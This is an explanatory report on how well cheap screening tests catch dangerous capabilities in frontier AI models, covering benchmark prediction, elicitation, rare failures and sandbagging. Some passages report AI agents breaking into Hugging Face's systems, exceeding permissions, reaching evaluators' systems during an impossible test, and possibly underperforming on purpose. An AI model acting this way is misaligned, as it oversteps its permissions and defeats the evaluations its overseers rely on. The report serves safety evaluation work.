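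As of May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy screened models by how much they had changed. A model received a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute in risk-relevant areas, or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

Some laws classify models by training compute alone. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and its developer must evaluate it. The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations.

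Training compute is an extremely cheap first measurement because a developer can estimate it before training begins, without running the model. But it doesn't directly measure what the model can do. OpenAI's framework notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. If this continues, a fixed compute threshold will miss a growing share of capable models.

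| Procedure | What the first stage measures | Does a fuller test follow a positive? | Is a negative final? | When does the result expire? | Published sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated test scores | Only if the safety group asks | It can be | At a new release or major change within scope | None |
| METR's template | Cheap test scores and type of training data | Yes | For that model | When the developer tests its next model | None |
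| Google DeepMind | Early-warning scores | It depends on the response plan | Until the next round | At the next round of tests | None |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Increase in effective compute, or time | Yes | Until the next trigger | At a fourfold increase or after six months of improvements | None |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | Yes, the developer must evaluate | No, the Commission can still designate the model | If training compute passes the threshold | None |
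| DIPSI | Blood glucose after two hours | No | Until the repeat test | At 24 to 28 weeks | 11% to 100% |

DIPSI is the only first-stage test in the table with published estimates of sensitivity. The estimates vary widely, but they at least show that the test can miss cases. None of the AI procedures has comparable estimates of how many dangerous systems it would miss.

### Acting before confirmation

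Developers have sometimes applied safeguards without establishing that a model needed them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections, although it had not determined whether the model had reached the capability threshold that required them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes these safeguards, which included classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic's policy called for stronger protections unless it could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so Anthropic treated an unresolved result as positive.

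Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but earlier models had been close to the threshold and this one was somewhat better. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in a public post that he believed releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as a model for other developers. OpenAI later gave GPT-5 the same rating, again without definitive evidence.

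These decisions resemble DIPSI because treatment came without confirmation, but the amount of testing beforehand was very different. A woman with a positive DIPSI result has had one blood test, while OpenAI had already obtained expert sessions and an outside assessment of ChatGPT agent. The results were mixed. The agent correctly answered four of 10 very hard biology questions, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3. It did no better than previous models on 350 virology questions, and it scored below the median expert on correcting laboratory protocols. The full evaluation was inconclusive, and another round of the same tests might have been too.

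Anthropic's decision was also easier to reverse than a DIPSI diagnosis, which stands even if a later reading is good. The company said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. Unneeded safeguards can still block legitimate questions and use extra computing power.

In 2026, OpenAI acted on preliminary test results before confirming them. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the tests could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. The company had reached this conclusion the night before. It immediately began tightening security, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the stricter requirements.

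The additional testing took about three and a half weeks. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Experts also examined Astra's attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, development would have continued under weaker controls for those weeks.

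OpenAI now uses a similar rule to monitor models during training and testing. Cheap detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators, and the most serious alerts go to staff. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

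## How well do cheap AI tests predict the results of expensive ones?

A cheap first test is useful only if it predicts the result of the full evaluation. On ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), a few cheap scores typically predict the expensive ones to within about five or six points out of 100, as long as expensive scores are already available for similar models. The errors can be much larger when a new model is stronger than all earlier ones. Benchmark scores have also poorly predicted how much AI helps novices in a laboratory, which is closer to what a safety evaluator needs to know.

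### Filling in missing scores

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. No model had been run on every benchmark, and only 23.3% of the possible scores were available. The researchers tried to predict the rest.

Cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones because scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. A model that does well in mathematics competitions usually does well at programming too. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models. The first is roughly general ability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second separates types of task, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other.

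The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from small parts of the table with no gaps, such as 13 benchmarks that all had scores for the same six models. Two factors will usually explain much of the variation among six models. Better evidence comes from a test in which Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores and then predicted them. Their predictions were most accurate with two factors, and adding more made them worse.

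Their method, called matrix completion, starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. It has five steps:

1. Convert each percentage score *s* to log(*s* / (100 − *s*)). On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% is about 17 times as large as a rise from 50% to 51%.
2. Rescale the scores on each benchmark so that all benchmarks have the same average and spread.
3. Calculate how far each model and each benchmark is from the overall average. These differences give a first estimate of every score.
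4. Correct the estimate with two numbers for each model (*u*₁ and *u*₂) and two for each benchmark (*v*₁ and *v*₂). The correction is *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂. To find the numbers, the program holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it fits the models' numbers to the known scores, then does the reverse, and repeats.
5. Use the result to fill the gaps, and convert the predictions back to ordinary scores.

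The fourth step allows for a model that is better at coding, say, than its general ability would suggest.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the method by hiding half of each model's known scores and predicting them. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points when predicting each benchmark's average score for every model.

They then looked for a small set of cheap tests that could predict the others, and chose five from 25 low-cost benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), Aider Polyglot (editing code), and MATH-500 and AIME 2026 (mathematics). The median error with these five was 4.55 points. The best five they found at any price reduced it only to 3.93. Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the benchmarks and measured the error on the same table.

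### Predictions for new models

A triage evaluation would have to work on models released after it was designed. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, predicting the scores of each using only models released before it. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score for the new model, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten.

These figures are also too low, because the researchers counted the known scores as predictions with no error. With ten scores known for each model, the median error was 0.5 points for Grok 3 Beta and 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores in the table, compared with 79 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so almost half of Grok 3 Beta's "predictions" were certain to be right.

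The typical model in this test had 34 scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the median error on the scores the method wasn't given was probably about 6 points when it was given five scores and 4.6 points when it was given ten. So the five extra tests help, but much less than the published figures imply.

### When the predictions fail

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that predictions were worse for benchmarks with widely varying scores, few tested models, or no close match among the other benchmarks. Predictions were also worse for models with few known scores or no similar model in the table, and when the table contained only old models.

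Several of these problems could affect a test for dangerous capabilities. Such a test may have few published results, and a new model will have few scores of its own. A collection of safety tests was the hardest benchmark to predict from any other single benchmark. Its best correlation with another benchmark was 0.62, compared with a median of 0.97. This is only one benchmark, so other safety tests may be easier to predict.

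Some of the high correlations are also weaker evidence than they appear. Scores on GDPval (professional work) and WideSearch (web research) had a correlation of 0.99, but only five models had taken both tests. All five were frontier models, and the strongest overall tended to score highest on both.

The researchers built a second program to estimate how reliable each prediction is. Among the fifth of predictions rated most reliable, the median error was only 1.83 points. An evaluator could accept those predictions and run the actual tests for the rest. This would save the most testing on models that resemble earlier ones, which are probably the models an evaluator is least worried about.

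Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, tested matrix completion under harder conditions by leaving out every other model from the same developer when they predicted a model's scores. The average error was about 10 points on each of two collections of benchmarks. That is worse than the results above, but the comparison isn't exact, because an average is more sensitive to large errors than a median and these collections had only 18 and 16 tasks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found no clear effect from leaving out a developer's other models, so the different data may explain much of the gap.

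Both teams tested their methods by hiding scores at random. In practice, the choice of benchmarks depends on who made the model, when it came out and how well people expect it to do, so the gaps are not random. If developers tend not to publish results on dangerous capabilities, for example, the table will be missing many of the scores that a safety evaluator needs most.

### Asking fewer questions

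Another way to save money is to run only a small part of the expensive test. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of estimating a new model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 questions. It tested them on 19 benchmarks.

The simplest method is to choose the questions at random and report the average score. Most other methods also use the full results of earlier models. With regression, for example, the researchers used those results to learn how answers to the 50 questions relate to the score on the whole test, then used this relationship to predict the new model's score.

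They fitted each method on a random three-quarters of the models and tested it on the rest. Separately, they fitted each method on the weakest half of the models and tested it on the strongest 30%.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
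| Corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

*Average error in percentage points across 19 benchmarks.*

Among similar models, regression reduced the error by an average of 37%. But when the new models were stronger, its error was about three times that of a plain average. A larger sample can't correct this, because the relationship that held for weak models did not hold for strong ones. With 200 questions, regression was still off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average.

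The corrected average, known as augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), was the only method that still beat the plain average overall. It uses earlier models' answers to predict how the new model would do on the questions it wasn't given. It then checks the same kind of prediction against the questions the model did answer, and adjusts for the error. This means bad predictions distort the estimate less, but the gain over the plain average was small, at 12.6% with 50 questions and 2.3% with 200.

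Choosing questions carefully mattered surprisingly little, since regression on random questions beat most of the methods that selected them. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) also treats the problem as ordinary regression, and reports that two standard statistical techniques beat every other method on benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers.

*Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) compared a new model's answers with stored answers from models that had already taken the whole test. In some cases this reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of more than ten. The method assumes that some of the stored answers come from models similar to the new one. With four legal questions, its average error was 6.8 points, compared with 19.6 for a plain average. On mathematics, however, the plain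 average was better once the model had answered 64 questions, with an error of 3.9 points against 7.0.

### What this means for a frontier model

The results of Zeng and Papailiopoulos look much better than those of Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, mainly because the two teams tested different situations. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used every model released before the one they were predicting, which often included models of similar strength. Some of the 27 new models, such as GPT-4.1 nano, were small and never at the frontier. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt deliberately tested only models that were stronger than every model used for fitting.

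The teams also predicted different things and measured error differently. One predicted scores on other benchmarks and reported the median error, which a few very bad predictions barely affect. The other predicted scores on the rest of the same benchmark and reported the average error.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that their method isn't designed to predict a stronger model's results from those of weaker models alone. They found that high-scoring models' results were easier to predict than low-scoring ones', but the table usually included other high-scoring models for comparison.

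If a new frontier model is only slightly better than its predecessors, the more favourable results probably apply. If it is a large advance, or its developer trained it in a new way, the results for stronger models are a better guide. With five known scores, the error for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, was 7.2 points, one of the largest among the 27 models. An evaluator can't always tell in advance which kind of model it has.

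Cheap benchmarks also stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. GPT-5.2 scored 100% on AIME 2025, so that test can't show whether a later model is better at mathematics. Two models with perfect scores could differ greatly on harder tasks.

Averaging scores on randomly chosen questions from the expensive test is safer, because it doesn't depend on earlier models. But it needs a test with many short questions. It is much less useful for a test of a few long agent tasks, where each takes hours and a small sample may contain only two or three.

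### How many dangerous systems would a prediction miss?

Suppose an evaluator uses predicted scores to decide which systems take an expensive test, and considers a system dangerous if it scores above some threshold on that test. If the prediction errors are normally distributed around zero, their standard deviation is the median absolute error divided by 0.6745, so a median of 4.83 points gives a standard deviation of about 7.2 points.

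Half of the systems exactly at the threshold would have predicted scores below it, so an evaluator who used the threshold as the cut-off would miss them. To catch 95% of the systems at the threshold, the evaluator would have to lower the cut-off by 1.645 standard deviations, or about 12 points.

| Cut-off lowered by | Flagged: systems at the threshold | Flagged: systems 10 points above it | Flagged: systems 10 points below it |
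|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 92% | 8% |
| 5 points | 76% | 98% | 24% |
| 10 points | 92% | 99.7% | 50% |
| 12 points | 95% | 99.9% | 61% |
| 15 points | 98% | Over 99.9% | 76% |

*Calculated for normally distributed errors with a median size of 4.83 points.*

The evaluator would rarely miss a system far above the threshold, but catching nearly all of those just above it would mean giving the full test to most systems 10 points below it. The first test can still save money if it is as cheap as a question-based one.

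Twelve points is the minimum margin, however, and it rises to about 15 if the real median error with five known scores is about 6 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also calculated 27-point-wide ranges that should contain 90% of the true scores. If the errors are symmetrical, an evaluator would need a margin of about 13.5 points to catch 95% of systems at the threshold, even with half of each model's known scores available.

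No fixed margin is safe if the errors are mostly in one direction. Regression fitted on weak models will probably underestimate strong ones, because its estimates tend towards the scores it was fitted on. If it underestimated them by an average of 13.6 points, the average error in the table of question-sampling methods, a 12-point margin would still miss more than half of the systems at the threshold.

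Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report a result close to a measure of sensitivity. They used their predictions to complete each benchmark's ranking of models, then checked how many of the true top tenth appeared in the predicted top tenth. The median across benchmarks was 72.4%. If the top tenth were the dangerous models, a screen that flagged one model in ten would have missed more than a quarter of them. The figure for predicted scores alone is probably lower, because the rankings also included known scores. An evaluator could catch more of the dangerous models by flagging more than a tenth of all models.

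### Do benchmark scores predict what people can do?

These calculations treat the score on the expensive benchmark as the truth. But a safety evaluator may want to know whether a model would help someone cause harm, which trials with human participants measure more directly.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet. The researchers chose models that did well on biology benchmarks and removed the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

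On those benchmarks, leading models had outperformed experts. In the laboratory, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

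In the recorded conversations, the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong genetic sequences and materials for molecular cloning, the task of assembling pieces of DNA. These errors may help explain why the models helped so little. Biology questions also don't test whether someone can handle equipment or keep a sample uncontaminated.

If the laboratory trial is the reference standard, the benchmarks gave a false alarm, because they suggested that the models could greatly help novices and the trial found no clear benefit. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, they reached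 the step more often than people without AI did. More skilled users or later models might have turned that progress into more completed tasks.

A study of computer-based work found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The groups were small, with 10 people on the written questions and 47 on the programming and agent tasks.

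The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a model's own score can overestimate what it enables a novice to do. The score can also underestimate it, because a benchmark usually allows one answer per question, while a person can spend hours asking follow-up questions and comparing several models. Only an underestimate would cause a cheap test used for triage to miss a dangerous system.

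The two trials used models from about the same period, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the AI. Good benchmark scores went with a large benefit to novices in computer-based biology, but not in laboratory work. As with gestational diabetes, the accuracy of the cheap test depends heavily on which reference standard is used.

Benchmark and trial results also differ outside biology. Hong and colleagues point out that randomised trials in education, political persuasion and software development, including one by METR in 2025, have often produced results that benchmarks would not have suggested.

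None of these studies measures the sensitivity of a test for dangerous capabilities. To do that, researchers would have to run both the cheap test and the full evaluation on the same models, including several dangerous ones. The two biology trials can't provide this comparison because participants could use several models at once, so the results don't show how dangerous any one model was.

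## Why would a dangerous AI system pass a cheap test?

A dangerous system can pass a cheap test even if the test's scores usually predict the result of the full evaluation well. The best-documented reason is weak elicitation, meaning the evaluator puts too little effort into getting the model to perform as well as it can. A test may also measure the wrong ability or use too few runs to catch a rare behaviour. A negative result can go out of date, and a system could underperform on purpose. If the full evaluation has the same flaw as the cheap test, evaluators may not notice the miss, and the cheap test will look more accurate than it is.

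### Weak elicitation

A model that refuses to answer scores zero even if it knows the answers. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, which OpenAI was preparing to release for anyone to download and modify. On written questions about biological threats, the normal version scored about 0% because it always refused, while human experts scored about 20%. The researchers then trained it to stop refusing and trained it further in biology, and it beat the experts. OpenAI's safety group still judged the retrained model to be below the High threshold, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025).

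The same approach barely helped in cybersecurity. The original model never refused those tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Further training raised its score only slightly, and none of the other methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four percentage points.

OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the highest settings and the best available scaffold. But an outside evaluator may have access only to the public version.

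The scaffold can make a large difference to a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning from one step to the next. The second run cost $19,000 and the first $26,000, so good elicitation doesn't always cost more. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% in the official set-up. ARC Prize defended its standard set-up as the fairest way to compare models, which is reasonable for a ranking, but a safety evaluator needs to know what a model can do with the best scaffold a user might give it.

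In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models built scaffolds for weaker ones. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91% on four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, without retraining. Most of the gain came from moving work out of the model and into ordinary code, and the builders learned from labelled examples from each test. The result is therefore weak evidence of the model's own ability. But someone using the model to cause harm would have the whole system, including the code.

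Evaluators also limit how many tokens a model can process in each attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models with much larger token budgets than usual.

| Test | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
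| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests left little room for gains, partly because their usual budgets were already large. The researchers also scored somewhat generously, counting an attempt as successful if any of its submitted answers was correct. In half the attempts, they told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

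In cybersecurity, a small token budget hides much more of what a model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from about two hours to 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so as the budget shrinks, models fail the hardest tasks first.

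AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at about $10. At that price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's cyber suite would cost about $3,550. This is less than one run of PaperBench costs, but far too much for a first test that is meant to cost about $100.

Staff time adds to the cost. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting scaffolds for two models and did less for the others. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, that is about $12,000 to $18,000. However, the paper also cites a study of six frontier models in four configurations, which found that the scaffold had little effect on measured safety once the test format was held constant. Scaffolds may affect what a model can do more than how safely it behaves.

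Small losses from a test's set-up can add up to a large drop in a model's measured performance. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) calculates that if nine features of the set-up each preserve 95% of performance, only 63% remains. Readers often can't tell whether this has happened. In the paper's audit of published evaluations, only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning mode was on.

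### Measuring the wrong ability

A test of general AI ability can miss a specialised danger, just as a two-hour glucose reading misses a woman whose glucose is high only before she eats. A model trained on biological data might do badly at mathematics and general knowledge but still have dangerous abilities in biology.

METR calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities" in its template. The template also has separate hazard tests and a condition on biological and chemical training data, which help to catch dangerous models that pass these benchmarks. METR notes that biological design tools may need evaluation that the template doesn't cover.

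Tests in the same field can give different results too. After its extra training, gpt-oss scored higher than experts on the written questions about biological threats but lower at finding errors in laboratory protocols. An evaluator who used only the protocol test would have concluded that the model was below expert level. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss did well on hacking challenges written for high-school students, but it scored 0% in simulated networks unless it had hints.

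The remedy is to test each danger separately and flag a model that scores highly on any of the tests, as METR's template does.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in the test

Safety evaluators also want to know how often a system does something harmful that nobody asked for. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Such behaviour may be too rare to appear in a short test but still occur after release, when people use the system far more often.

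A simple calculation shows how little a clean result can rule out. Suppose that the system fails with probability *p* in each run and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably possible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. With 300 runs, *p* is about 1%, so a system that never failed in those runs could still fail about 10,000 times in a million uses.

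| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 runs | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | 1 |

An evaluator would need about three million runs without a failure to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above one in a million.

Even these figures hold only if the test runs resemble real use. If an evaluator sends the same request 300 times, the results mostly show how the system responds to that request.

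The rule applies to a result that OpenAI published in September 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. That is clearly a large improvement, but how high the true rate could still be depends on the number of runs. With no failures in 100 independent runs, it could be as high as 3%, and with none in 1,000, as high as 0.3%.

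Evaluators can learn more from the same number of requests by measuring how close each one came to producing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability *p* that each request will produce a harmful answer, even when the model normally refuses. It converts each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), and fits a line to the ten highest. The highest score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so the line can be extended to predict the highest score among many more requests.

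Misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the settings tested, the method underestimated the worst risk 34% of the time. It depends heavily on the ten highest scores, which vary from one sample of requests to another, and it assumes that later requests resemble those in the test.

Another approach is to modify the model so that it produces the rare behaviour more often, then study the examples. Xun and colleagues compared ways of doing this on a small model and checked the results against a billion recorded responses. Instructing the model to produce the behaviour took little compute, but the examples were unlike those that occur naturally. Training the model on real examples worked better than the low-compute methods, but only after about a million model runs. No method was accurate while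 using little compute, even for behaviours as simple as using a swear word.

### Changes after the test

A correct negative result can become wrong when someone changes the system. Under OpenAI's framework, a model may need new tests if the company lets users fine-tune it, releases its weights (the numbers that make up the model) or adds significant new features. Once the weights are public, other people can make such changes without telling the evaluator. OpenAI therefore argues that tests of a model like gpt-oss should cover the ways a malicious user could modify it.

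The system can also improve without any change to the model. A stronger model released after the test could build a better scaffold for the tested model, as in the experiment by Qian and colleagues. AISI points out that more people will be able to afford the large budgets that reveal a model's full ability as the cost per token falls.

It is less certain how far extra computing can take an old model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing would need about 25 times as much computing at run time to perform as well. It also finds that the gains from extra run-time computing level off. But *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no levelling off when it tested seven models on two simulated attacks. The limit probably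 depends on the task, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that a model that failed a cyber test with little computing would also fail with a lot.

India can schedule its repeat DIPSI test because pregnancy follows a known timetable, but an AI system can change on the day someone connects it to a new tool. A regular retest, such as the six-monthly one in METR's template, would catch gradual improvement, but the rules should also require a new test after any sudden change.

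### Systems that respond to being tested

Unlike a glucose level, an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently. It might also deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on research with more than 30 advanced systems. According to the law firm CMS's summary of the report, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but there was not yet evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. Deliberate underperformance was therefore probably not a common reason for low scores in 2025. The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because successful underperformance would look like an ordinary low score.

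In the same month, AISI published the results of an exercise that evaluated ten methods of detecting such behaviour. Its May 2026 report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, draws partly on 25 interviews with experts to examine how advances in AI could make oversight less reliable.

AISI describes a cyber evaluation that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. Cheating of this kind would normally raise a score, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm than a miss. But it shows that a test result can depend on how a system reacts to the test.

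OpenAI's framework gives two possible responses to sandbagging. The evaluator can find a testing method that overcomes it, or replace the measured score with a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored without sandbagging. The second option requires some evidence of the model's real ability, such as results from tests where it had no incentive to underperform.

### When both tests miss the same systems

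DIPSI is judged against a fasting test, so errors in the fasting test can make DIPSI look less accurate than it is. But if a cheap AI test misses the same dangerous systems as the test used to check it, the cheap test looks more accurate than it is.

Suppose that there are 100 dangerous systems and that a fault in the set-up hides 30 of them from both tests. The full evaluation finds the other 70, and the cheap test flags 63 of those. An evaluator who treats the full evaluation as the truth would calculate the cheap test's sensitivity as 63 out of 70, or 90%. Its true sensitivity is 63 out of 100, or 63%. In general, if both tests miss a share *h* of the dangerous systems for the same reason, and the cheap test flags a share *s* of the rest:

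Measured sensitivity = *s*

True sensitivity = *s* × (1 − *h*)

The measured sensitivity is wrong because the cheap test and the full evaluation miss the same systems. If the full evaluation instead missed 30 of the 100 dangerous systems at random and the cheap test flagged 90 of the 100, the cheap test would also flag about 90% of the 70 that the full evaluation found, and the measured sensitivity would be right.

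In practice, both tests are quite likely to miss the same dangerous system, because the same people often run them with the same software and the same version of the model. If that version refuses to answer in one test, it will probably refuse in the other. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* blames GPT-5.6 Sol's low score partly on a scaffold that discarded the model's reasoning and cut off its earlier history. A longer and more expensive test with the same scaffold would have had the same fault.

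Gringras and Salahshoor similarly argue that several safeguards against a misleading result can fail together in published evaluations, perhaps because researchers with little money or limited access to a model have to cut corners in several places at once. They didn't test this explanation, and nobody seems to have measured how often a cheap AI test and a full evaluation both miss the same dangerous system.

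The full evaluation therefore needs to differ from the cheap test in more than length. It could use another scaffold, a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and a separate team. Evaluators can also check a test against cases they found another way. For example, AISI estimated the false-negative rate of an automated monitor that looks for cheating by comparing its results with examples that staff had identified by hand.

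### Which misses would a lower cut-off prevent?

A lower cut-off works best when a flaw in the test takes roughly the same number of points off every model's score. If a small token budget lowers each model's score by about 12 points, as it did on average in FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the evaluator can lower the cut-off by 12 points, on top of the margin for errors in predicting one score from another. But the loss varies by model and test. It was 37 points for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and AISI finds that newer models gain more from larger budgets. A fixed adjustment may therefore be too small for the models most likely to be dangerous.

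A margin can also allow for gradual improvement after the test, but it won't catch a model that scores zero because it refuses, or one that deliberately scores low enough to pass.

If the test measures the wrong ability, lowering the cut-off catches only the dangerous systems that also do fairly well on the ability it measures. Similarly, a clinic could lower the two-hour glucose cut-off to find more of the women whose glucose is high only before they eat, but it would also flag many healthy women. Adding a fasting reading would detect high fasting glucose more directly.

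An evaluator who flags a system after a single failure can't lower the cut-off any further. Catching more systems that rarely behave dangerously requires more runs or a better way of finding failures.

Lowering the cut-off also doesn't help when both tests miss the same dangerous systems. In the example with 100 dangerous systems, the evaluator could lower the cut-off until the cheap test flagged all 100. The full evaluation would still clear the 30 it can't detect, and the cheap test's measured sensitivity would be 100%.

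## What would a missed AI system cost, and when is skipping the full test justified?

Skipping the full test is justified only when the expected loss from a miss is smaller than the cost of testing. This may well be true of a small system with few users, but rarely of a model with hundreds of millions, because a loss of a few cents per user can add up to far more than the cost of the test.

### What a miss can cost

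A missed system most directly harms its own users. It may delete their work or encourage them to do something reckless. People can also misuse a model to harm others, for example by attacking a computer network or developing a biological weapon. An autonomous agent can also damage outsiders' property when nobody told it to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

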